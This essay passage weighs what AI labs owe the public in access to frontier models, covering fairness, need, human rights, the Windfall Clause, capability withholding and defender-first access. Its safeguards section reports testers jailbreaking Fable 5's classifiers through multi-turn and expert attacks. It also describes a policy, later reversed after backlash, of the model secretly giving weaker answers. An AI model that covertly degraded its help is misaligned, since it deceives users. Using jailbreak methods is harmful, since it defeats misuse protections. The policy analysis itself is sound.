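Anthropic's position is different because no charity controls it. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance this purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects. But under the same statute, directors owe no duty to members of the public because of their interest in that purpose, and only shareholders with a large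 enough stake can sue over how directors strike the balance. A biology student whose requests Fable 5 blocked couldn't use this law to sue Anthropic for failing to benefit humanity.

### What the public contributed, and what it risks

Labs train their models on text, images and code that other people made, and they build on decades of publicly funded research. H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls argued that people who gain from a joint effort owe a fair share in return, and this principle of fairness applies to labs. Robert Nozick replied that you can't create an obligation by giving people something they never asked for. His objection doesn't help the labs much, because they chose to collect the data.

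A better objection is that everyone builds on other people's work. A novelist learns to write from library books and doesn't owe the library's other readers a free novel. But labs use far more of other people's work than a novelist does, and their models can compete with the people who supplied it. A songwriter whose songs helped train a music generator has a more specific grievance than the authors whose books the novelist read.

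Even so, the songwriter's grievance is mainly about money, and an account on the model won't necessarily satisfy her. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) discuss contribution as a reason to share profits, since generative AI draws economic value from "centuries of human effort". They mention licensed data sets that pay creators, and leave open whether creators should get more as the model continues to earn money. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors, but that case depended on the company having downloaded pirated books and didn't establish a general right for contributors.

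Labs' debt to public research is a reason for them to publish their own findings. Scientists can build on each other's work because they publish it, and a lab that uses the shared literature but publishes nothing gives nothing back. But the findings needn't include a model's weights or the methods that make it dangerous.

Labs also impose risks on people who never agreed to them. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Windfall Clause* that it would be highly undesirable for a few companies to collect vast profits from AI, partly because humanity will have borne the risk.

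The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers impose risks on strangers without getting everyone's consent, which would be impossible, but they expose one another to roughly the same danger and all get the use of the roads. Someone who faces AI-assisted fraud and gets nothing from AI could say that the risk imposed on them doesn't meet Hansson's condition.

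Under Hansson's test, a lab could meet the complaint by sharing the benefits more widely or by reducing the risk. People at risk also need to know about it, so the argument from risk supports disclosure more directly than the argument from contribution does. It is a poor argument for release, because giving more people a dangerous model may increase the risk that prompted the complaint. This is why labs withhold some capabilities to prevent misuse.

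### Need and equal standing

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer argued that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. This duty doesn't depend on whether we caused the problem or promised to help. A company with a model that could diagnose patients who have no doctor would seem to have this duty.

But the duty applies only where the need is great and helping requires little sacrifice. Most of what people do with a frontier model isn't urgent. Helping also requires more than it would with ordinary software, because every answer takes computing time. In the same 2025 statement, OpenAI said that it couldn't supply nearly as much AI as the world wanted and had to impose usage limits. Computing time given to a clinic might therefore be unavailable to a paying customer or another clinic.

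Duties to help also usually leave some choice about whom to help and how, so a lab could say that it does its part by giving to malaria charities. That answer is weaker when only the lab can help. If only one company's model could find the flaw in a hospital's software before an attacker does, giving to charity wouldn't protect the hospital. But the company could run the model for the hospital and send it the results. Even in this case, the argument supports only a duty to help particular people, which is much less than a duty to release the model to everyone.

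Directors' duty to serve the company doesn't forbid such generosity. As O'Keefe and colleagues explain, American courts leave managers wide discretion over corporate gifts, on the theory that giving can benefit the company. Courts might object to a ruinously large gift, but not to a free service for clinics.

Justice could support a broader claim than charity does. If employers came to expect every applicant to use a strong model, or if people needed one to deal with courts, banks and tax offices, someone without access would have trouble getting a job or defending their rights. Seger and colleagues point out that AI tools could already be an equaliser for people who can't easily reach a doctor, or who lack the education to put a complaint in formal language. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has argued that justice requires that people have what they need to live as equals with their fellow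 citizens. If they came to need a model for that, access to it would matter in the way access to education does.

The main objection is that people may need a good model without needing the best one. Someone who wants help with a tax form can use an older model. But this is less true when people compete. In a lawsuit, a model that was fine last year may leave you at a disadvantage if your opponent has a much better one. So the size of the gap between models matters. By Anthropic's figures, Fable 5.2 nearly matched Mythos 5.2 on scientific research tasks, so scientists outside the vetted programmes had little reason to complain. Security testers had more reason, because their blocked requests still went to a much older model.

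The duty also might not fall on the lab. We don't expect a textbook publisher to guarantee everyone's education, and governments could buy access for people who need it or regulate labs as they regulate utilities. Such regulation has precedent in English and American law, which has long required innkeepers and common carriers, such as ferries and railways, to serve travellers without arbitrary refusals. Justice is the most likely basis for broad access in the future, but the case depends on how necessary the models become, and they aren't yet necessary for everyone.

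### The human right to share in scientific progress

International law addresses access more directly than these moral arguments do. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) made this a treaty obligation for the states that join.

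In General Comment 25 (2020), the UN committee that oversees the Covenant interpreted the "benefits" covered by this right to include the material results of science, such as vaccines and fertilisers, as well as scientific knowledge and information. It said states should ensure equal access to the applications of science, particularly when people need them to enjoy other rights, such as health or education. It also said people should be able to get information about a technology's risks and benefits. The committee discussed AI as well, and asked states to require companies, especially large technology companies, to check their effects on human rights.

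On a natural reading, then, a government should care whether its citizens can use a model that would improve their health or schooling, and should make sure they can learn about its risks. The right doesn't obviously require access to every product as soon as it's invented. The Covenant lets states limit rights by law for the general welfare, and the committee supports precaution where a technology could do serious harm.

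This right is hard to use against a lab mainly because the Covenant binds states. The United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it. Article 15 also protects authors' material interests in their own scientific work, which a company might cite to defend its control over a model. Defenders of the right can answer that states often meet their obligations by regulating companies, and that under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should respect human rights wherever they operate. But respecting a right means not interfering with it, so defenders need a further argument to show that a company must provide what the right guarantees.

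### The comparison with essential medicines

Philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades over whether drug companies must share medicines that people will die without. Their work provides that further argument for at least one kind of product.

Paul Hunt, the UN's special rapporteur on the right to health from 2002 to 2008, argued in a report published in 2009 that a company with a patent on a life-saving medicine must take reasonable steps to make it as accessible as possible to all who need it, within a viable business model. He treated the patent as part of a bargain in which society gives the company a temporary monopoly and the company takes on responsibilities in return. Nozick takes the opposite view, that his researcher owes nobody anything. The reply to Nozick is that a patent gives you more than ownership of what you made. It also stops other people from making the same thing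 with their own materials, so the state that grants this power can attach conditions to it.

International trade rules already allow such conditions. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, a government can issue a compulsory licence, which lets another manufacturer produce a patented drug without the owner's consent if it pays the owner. In *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* (2011), Allen Buchanan, Tony Cole and Robert Keohane extended the idea beyond medicine. They argued that the slow spread of valuable innovations can be unjust, and proposed an international institution that could use compulsory licences, among other tools, to speed it up.

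Compulsory licensing would work badly for AI models. A patent application has to explain how the invention works, so another manufacturer can make it once the legal barrier is gone. A lab protects its weights mainly by keeping them secret, so suspending its legal rights would not give the government the weights. The government would have to order the lab to hand them over or to serve particular customers, which is much more intrusive than letting a rival company make a patented drug.

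Medicines and models also differ in who gets hurt by misuse. A patient who misuses a heart drug mostly endangers himself, whereas someone who uses a model to write working attacks endangers other people. The need for an essential medicine is also easier to establish. The World Health Organization has kept a list of essential medicines since 1977, based on the priority health needs of populations. There is no comparable list of essential AI capabilities, and it would be hard to write one for a general-purpose model whose many uses range from vital to trivial.

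The comparison still helps, because medicine has several ways to meet a need without making every drug available to everyone. Doctors prescribe drugs to patients who need them. Since 1987 Merck has given away ivermectin, which treats river blindness, to people who couldn't afford it. Aidan Hollis and Thomas Pogge's proposed Health Impact Fund would pay companies according to how much a drug improves health, if they agreed to sell it at cost. Similarly, labs might let clinics use a model for free, or a public fund might pay labs for measured benefits. Either would answer the argument from need better than a general release at a price most of the world can't afford.

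### Benefits without access

Seger and colleagues use the example of a drug discovery tool to show that people can benefit from a tool without having access to it. Only a fairly small group, mainly pharmaceutical researchers, would gain much from using it directly, and someone could also use it to find new toxins for chemical weapons. A designated user could therefore run it in a controlled setting, and the resulting medicines could go to anyone who needs them.

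O'Keefe and colleagues propose something similar for money in The Windfall Clause. AI companies would commit to donating part of any profits so large that only an economic transformation could produce them, and they would sign while such profits still looked unlikely. The money would go to humanity broadly, for instance to retrain people who lost their jobs to automation.

The donation depends on the company's profits as a share of world economic output, and it works like income tax brackets. The company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

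O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. The company would donate 1% of about $2.4 trillion of its profit ($24 billion) and 20% of the next $2.3 trillion or so ($464 billion), for a total of $488 billion that year. It would keep about $4.5 trillion.

A company signing in 2019 would have faced a much smaller expected cost. The paper put it at about $650 million, assuming a 1% chance of ever earning such profits and discounting future payments at roughly 10% a year. That is about 60% more than the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave that year. The low expected cost helps make the clause legal, since courts judge a company's decision by what its managers could know when they made it. The expected cost rises as success becomes more likely, and at a 10% chance of the same profits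 it would be ten times as high.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the profits might be better overall than the clause, and would reduce a company's obligation if taxes and donations together became too heavy. But a company can sign the clause without waiting for a political majority, and the money could go anywhere, whereas a national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it. They are less confident that the clause could prevent evasion. Good drafting could close some loopholes, but it wouldn't stop a company determined to break its word.

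A later formal model, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), adds another possible advantage. If every company has pledged part of the prize, each has less to gain by winning, which could weaken the incentive to take risks to win. Companies would still dislike paying for causes they don't support, so their willingness to sign depends partly on who distributes the money.

The clause's biggest weakness in meeting the public's claims today is how late it would start. World output is now somewhat over $100 trillion a year, so a company would owe nothing until its annual profits passed about $100 billion. The clause also doesn't affect who may use a model or what people know about it. Someone could receive a generous yearly payment from a lab and still be shut out of the work that the lab's customers do. The payment may therefore answer a complaint about sharing the gains from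 AI, but not one about equal standing.

### What it means to "democratise" AI

Labs often describe wide access as "democratising AI", which can make it sound as if democracy required release. Seger and colleagues found that people use the phrase to mean four things: letting more people use AI, letting more people help develop it, spreading its profits, and spreading influence over decisions about it. Fable 5 let more people use AI without letting outsiders modify the model, and a Windfall Clause would spread profits without widening use.

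Researchers are often no more precise. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024), a study of papers on language technology and machine learning, found that of the papers it analysed for the theme of democratisation, 75% gave no goal for it and 59% didn't explain how it would come about. The goals that papers did give were mainly about access and use.

Seger and colleagues think influence over decisions should come first, because it can settle conflicts among the other three. If the people affected by a model decided, through a fair process, that only licensed specialists should use it, restricting it would be the democratic choice. Societies already restrict some medicines this way. They would prefer to describe availability alone with a term such as "broad accessibility". Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, build on this view with a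 scale for judging how far an organisation has involved the public in its decisions. They count Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, two experiments in asking members of the public about AI rules, as first steps.

Altman's principles of April 2026 use "democratization" for two promises, that everyone will get access to AI and that labs alone won't make the key decisions about it. These promises could conflict. If voters wanted OpenAI to hold a model back, it would have to disappoint either them or the people waiting to use it. Putting the public's decision first would resolve that conflict, but other claims to access would remain. A majority could vote to withhold a model from a minority who badly needed it, and even if the vote was fair, those people would still have a complaint based on need or justice.

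## How much capability may be held back to prevent misuse?

Even people who think labs owe the public broad access usually agree, roughly, that a lab may withhold an ability when the expected harm that release would add is greater than the benefit users would lose. They disagree about how much harm a particular ability would do, and how much of that harm the lab could prevent by other means.

### The test as an inequality

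Written out, a lab may withhold an ability when

*p* × *H* × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *a*) > *B*

Here *p* is the chance that someone would cause serious harm with the ability in a given year if the lab released it without safeguards, and *H* is the size of that harm. The term *s* is the share of such attacks that safeguards would stop, and *a* is the share of the remaining attacks that would have succeeded anyway with another tool. *B* is the benefit legitimate users would get from the release that year and couldn't get elsewhere.

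Suppose a model can turn known flaws in hospital software into working attacks. (The numbers here are invented.) Each year there is a 10% chance that someone would use it for a serious attack, which would cost $2 billion, so the expected harm is $200 million. Safeguards would stop 70% of attacks, leaving $60 million. No other tool can do the same, so *a* is zero. Security testers and hospitals would gain $40 million from the release, which is less than the remaining harm, so the lab should withhold the ability.

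If the lab improved its safeguards to stop 90% of attacks, the expected harm would fall to $20 million and the lab should release the model. Anthropic did roughly this between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. But stronger safeguards usually block more harmless requests too, which reduces the benefit of releasing.

Now suppose the safeguards still stop only 70% of attacks, but a rival starts selling the same ability with hardly any safeguards. If 90% of the attacks that get through would have happened anyway with the rival's model, the lab's release adds only $6 million of expected harm. Some legitimate users can also switch to the rival. If the rival's model provides half the benefit, the lab's release is still worth $20 million to users, so releasing becomes the better choice.

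The case for releasing instead of withholding depends on attackers being able to switch to the rival more easily than legitimate users can. If legitimate users could also get 90% of the benefit from the rival, the release would add only $4 million of benefit, less than the $6 million of harm, and the lab should still withhold. It's often plausible that attackers can switch more easily, since a hospital, for example, may need months to approve a new supplier.

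Relying on this test has two problems. If several labs each expect the others to release, each can conclude that its own release adds almost nothing, and they may all release an ability that they would all have preferred to keep off the market. The test also gives unstable answers when the possible harm is enormous. For a pathogen that could kill millions of people, the answer may depend on whether the yearly chance of misuse is one in a thousand or one in a million, and nobody can measure it that precisely.

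### What the hacking tests found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it.

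So the model can take over a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it a way in. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI has since built a similar network with basic protections, such as antivirus software. No model had finished it by June, though the best attempts reached step 21 of 23, according to the results AISI shared with Anthropic. None of these tests measures how many people would attempt such attacks or how much damage they would do, so *p* and *H* remain largely guesswork.

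The tests also don't clearly show how much Mythos Preview added to what attackers already had. GPT-5.5, which was publicly available, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between its three completions and Mythos Preview's six could easily be due to chance.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding flaws in software from writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of those flaws. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and much better than GPT-5.5.

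Mythos Preview's lead in finding flaws was less certain. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much running them. In curl, a heavily checked free software project, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

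Withholding the ability to find flaws is harder to justify than withholding the ability to exploit them, because attackers could already find many flaws with other tools and defenders benefit from finding them first. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the company made the same distinction when it let Fable 5.1 look for flaws but not write exploits.

### What the biology trial found

In biology, the main worry is that a model could help someone make a weapon they couldn't otherwise make. Models do well on written tests of biology, but making a virus also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work.

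Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled how to make a virus from its known genetic sequence. The tasks used a type of virus that doesn't cause disease and is used in gene therapy. Some participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with no safety classifiers switched on.

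In the trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant.

The people with AI did tend to get further, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they added after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success anywhere from somewhat less likely to more than twice as likely. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

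Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial can't rule out a real effect. It is still good evidence that high scores on written tests don't necessarily lead to success in the lab. But the models dated from mid-2025, well before Mythos, and the trial didn't test whether AI helps trained biologists.

Anthropic tested that with Mythos 5. Six pairs, each a biologist with a PhD and an AI expert, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist beat all three pairs that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

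Six pairs is a small sample, though, and all of them had access to the model, so there was no comparison group. Anthropic also couldn't check whether the biological designs from its tests would work in a laboratory. In a separate exercise on catastrophic scenarios, every team's plan had critical gaps. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for replacing world-leading weapons expertise, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It still thought the model could materially improve a well-resourced expert team's chances of developing a new weapon.

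This evidence supports restricting help with advanced research more than restricting answers to ordinary biology questions. An expert team might get help with virus design that it couldn't find elsewhere, whereas a student asking how vaccines work can find the same answer in a textbook.

### How well the safeguards work

If a lab can reliably block dangerous requests, it can release the model's other capabilities. Anthropic's pre-launch tests of Fable 5's cyber safeguards suggest that *s*, the share of attacks the safeguards stop, depends heavily on who is attacking.

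Fable 5's safeguards were very effective against simple attempts at misuse. One outside tester tried 30 publicly known ways to get round a model's safeguards, and Fable 5 didn't comply with any of the harmful requests made in a single message. An automated attacker given up to 400 turns got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also ran a public competition that drew about 100,000 attempts. Contestants found two bypasses, both for simpler tasks, but no universal bypass, which would unlock most hacking tasks at once. However, the competition used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and contestants couldn't automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in the conversation after being blocked. Real attackers may be able to do both.

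Skilled testers at AISI got further. Within a few hours they had a bypass that made Fable 5 answer individual questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, though not reliably a whole one. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand only several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to update them quickly if anyone published a universal bypass.

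The safeguards are therefore weakest against patient, well-funded groups, which are also the most able to cause great harm. Keeping the model from the public wouldn't fully solve this problem. Anthropic thought a determined state could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

Anthropic's figure of more than 99%, from after the June shutdown, covers only the technique that Amazon's researchers had reported, which Anthropic had trained a new classifier specifically to catch. It isn't an estimate of *s* for attacks in general.

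The new block may not pass the test. Anthropic says that even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write the one demonstration exploit that the technique had obtained from Fable 5. If weaker models could do everything in the report, as Anthropic also claims, *a* was close to one, and the classifier prevented almost no additional harm while blocking a larger number of harmless coding requests. The best argument for the classifier is that it helped get Fable 5 back on the market. Officials might also have worried that someone could extend the technique to more dangerous tasks.

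Anthropic's account of the favourable verdict from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation gives no success rates or hours of testing, so it is hard to compare with AISI's findings. Both assessments could be right, since safeguards can be much stronger than those on other models and still fail after experts have attacked them for a few days.

Outsiders have also claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic, replying to one researcher, said Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only general information that was already public. The company also reviewed recent use and found no evidence that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content out of the model. But such a review could miss an attack that the monitoring also failed to recognise.

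### What legitimate users lose

Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests at launch, arguing that it would otherwise have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. That is a reasonable defence of a temporary block, because programmers and writers got the model sooner and biologists still had Opus 4.8. But in July some users complained that Fable 5 was refusing basic biology questions and had become more restrictive about coding, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

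In August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says people should now see far fewer blocks when they ask about symptoms or lab results. But Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so professional researchers couldn't use it for drug development.

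Good and bad uses are hard to separate in this kind of work. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request about those components could look like a request for a poison.

The loss to researchers may be large. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1, the September version for vetted users, to design proteins that attach to targets in the body, an early step in making many drugs. Nearly 50% of its designs worked across 12 targets, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic calls typical. A drug researcher outside the vetted programme can't use the model for this. The programme reduces this loss for those it admits, but in September it had only just enrolled its first participants.

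Security testers had a similar problem. Fable 5.1 still passed requests for authorised test attacks, exploit writing and finding flaws in compiled programs to an Opus model. Users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards than with Fable 5. Part of that drop came from allowing other searches for flaws, so the figure doesn't show how much better the classifier had become at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

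Outsiders would need to know how often the safeguards stop someone who meant no harm to judge whether these blocks are worth it, and none of Anthropic's figures measures that. The 85% and 60% figures are reductions from a baseline the company didn't give. The launch figure (under 5% of Fable 5 sessions included a switch to Opus 4.8) combines rightful and wrongful blocks, and it leaves out people who stopped asking because they expected a refusal.

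Most of the requests that a very accurate classifier blocks can still be harmless, because malicious requests are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 requests in a million are malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of those but flags 2% of harmless requests. It will block 99 malicious requests and about 20,000 harmless ones. Cutting the false alarms by 85% would still leave about 3,000, or 30 for every malicious request it stops. Blocking that many harmless requests could be worth it to prevent weapons research, but not minor vandalism. Anthropic could let independent experts classify a random sample of blocked requests, which would give the public a real estimate of the share that are harmless.

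The 30-day data retention rule was another drawback, but only for organisations whose agreements with Anthropic said it would store none of their data, as Anthropic explains. They couldn't avoid the rule by using another company's cloud service, because it applied wherever the model was available, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

In September, after businesses objected, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without the data retention it had required, until its system for checking data on customers' own infrastructure was ready (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). That suggests Anthropic didn't consider retention essential for those customers.

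### Is safety an excuse?

Withholding a model can also be good for business, because calling it too dangerous to sell advertises how powerful it is. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public about a week before it launched Fable 5. The company may have benefited from the publicity, but its warning was not just hype. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits, although its advantage in finding flaws was less clear.

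The charge of market protection is harder to answer. At first, when a request triggered Fable 5's limit on helping with frontier model development, the model gave a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user, whereas the cyber and biology safeguards always notified them.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the system card passage that disclosed this. Anthropic planned to use methods such as altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, according to the original wording quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

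AI researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) collected their complaints in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy made it much more credible that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which would increase its power over them.

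Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it for weaknesses. A hidden one could be narrower and block fewer harmless requests.

That is a real advantage, but the secrecy did more harm than the 0.03% figure suggests. Anyone working on AI who got a poor answer could wonder whether Fable 5 had weakened it on purpose. Those who did get a weakened answer had no reason to try another model, and might have built on bad code.

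The limit is meant to avoid speeding up less careful developers, but Anthropic admits it is unsure how severe that risk is. Mowshowitz considers the limit legitimate even if the motive is partly competitive, though he called hiding the limit a serious mistake. It probably does little to slow OpenAI or Google, which have strong models of their own. It matters more to smaller developers and academic researchers, who have fewer alternatives.

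A restriction can pass the test even if Anthropic also profits from it. The profit motive still matters, because Anthropic supplies most of the estimates of danger, and outsiders have less reason to trust those estimates if the company gains from exaggerating them.

Anthropic's restrictions already give some evidence of its motives. The biology and cyber blocks send paying customers to a weaker model, and the company has repeatedly narrowed those blocks, as you'd expect if it dislikes the cost but takes the risk seriously. The limit on AI development affects far fewer customers and may hinder competitors, so it is weaker evidence of sincerity. The wider ban on building competing models applies no matter how careful the customer is, so it looks more like ordinary commercial protection.

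How Anthropic treats careful rivals would be better evidence of its motive. Biologists can apply for access with fewer restrictions by showing that their work is legitimate. If Anthropic offered the same to developers who could prove that their safeguards were as good as its own, that would support its stated reason, because it would be giving up a commercial advantage. If it refused them all, it would more likely be protecting its market. An outside auditor could also read the company's internal records from before the launch to see whether staff discussed the danger from careless developers or the sales the company might lose to competitors.

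## Should selected private organisations get a capability before everyone else?

A lab that keeps a hacking ability from the public can still give it first to organisations that protect software, so that they can repair flaws before attackers get the same ability. Policy researchers call this differential access, and a plainer name is defender-first access.

The argument for early access is that attackers and defenders search the same code for the same mistakes, but defenders need longer to act on what they find. If a company finds a flaw in the server software it makes for hospitals, it must write a patch (a correction to the code), test it, publish it and wait for customers to install it, while a criminal who finds the same flaw only needs a working attack. If both get a better search tool on the same day, the criminal may attack before the patch is installed.

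Software makers already get a head start of this kind on individual security flaws. A researcher who finds one tells the maker and by convention waits 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch appears. This works as long as nobody else finds the flaw first. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Oracle's Gambit* that AI undermines this practice, because anyone with a strong enough model can easily find the same flaw. They propose delaying attackers' access to the model instead.

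### Three levels of restriction

IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out three approaches for developers:

- **Promote Access** suits lower-risk abilities. The developer makes them widely available and encourages important defenders to adopt them.
- **Manage Access** suits medium-risk abilities. The developer controls distribution and puts certain defenders first.
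- **Deny by Default** suits higher-risk abilities. Only select defenders get them.

A developer chooses between these approaches based on what the model can do and on each defender's role and maturity. Maturity here roughly means whether the defender has the staff and systems to use the tool. Even the strictest approach gives some defenders access, because they need to prepare for when attackers have something similar.

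Anthropic has used something like all three approaches at once. It sells a code scanner built on its public models, relaxes some safeguards for verified security professionals, and has limited Mythos Preview to participants in Project Glasswing. The scheme is sensible, but it leaves the developer to decide what counts as medium or higher risk, and therefore who gets the tool.

A lab can also restrict access by user instead of by model. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes tying access to users' verified credentials and the category of risk, because the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. Credentials are better evidence of who is asking than of why, since a qualified security tester can also commit a crime.

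### Who joined Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April 2026 with twelve launch partners, counting itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the others as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. IBM announced in May that it had joined.

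Partners could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source organisations, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

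On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new group covered power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors mostly missing from the first group. Many of the new organisations maintain code that others rely on.

Anthropic's published general test for selecting partners is whether a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, the company estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet its security requirements. But Anthropic didn't publish the names of the 150 organisations or its estimate for each one, so outsiders can't check how it applied the test.

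Glasswing began with invitations, but in October Anthropic moved the scheme's members into the Specialized Access tier of its Cyber Verification Program. Security teams can apply to that programme for the level of access their work needs.

### What the first weeks produced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) gives the most detailed count. In about six weeks, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 flaws of all kinds, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

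Partners hadn't published most of these flaws, because describing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. The figures for open-source software are easier to judge, since Anthropic reported what happened at each stage. It used the model to scan more than 1,000 projects, and the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws. The table shows what happened to those the model rated high or critical.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
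|---|---|
| Flaws the model reported | 6,202 |
| Flaws that security reviewers had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that proved real | 1,587 |
| Checked flaws that reviewers also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| Flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

Reviewers confirmed that 91% of the flaws they checked were real but rated only 62% "high" or "critical", so the model often overrated severity. Anthropic expects nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws to be confirmed as high or critical, assuming those already checked are typical of the rest.

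The 530 include 175 that Anthropic passed on unchecked because maintainers asked for them directly. Maintainers had patched only 14% of the 530, but most were still well within the 90-day period. Anthropic also thinks it missed some patches released without a public notice.

### Did it make software safer?

These figures come from the company that runs the programme. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026), an economist at Queen Mary University of London, offers an independent test using public records of software flaws. The paper compares 13 Glasswing members (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese firms from all its models, so none of them could join Glasswing partway through.

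After they got access, the Glasswing members published about 120% more flaws relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 extra flaws per member each month on top of an earlier average of 29. The increase was larger for flaws that could do the most damage. The typical time between registering a flaw and publishing it also fell from 75 days to 22, so the increase did not come only from companies clearing a backlog.

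However, the size of the effect depends on the comparison group. Chinese firms are smaller and publish under different rules. When Mosk compared the members with 26 large non-Chinese firms instead, the increase was only about 40%, and the evidence for it was statistically weaker. That comparison stops in May, before Glasswing expanded, so it may miss later gains.

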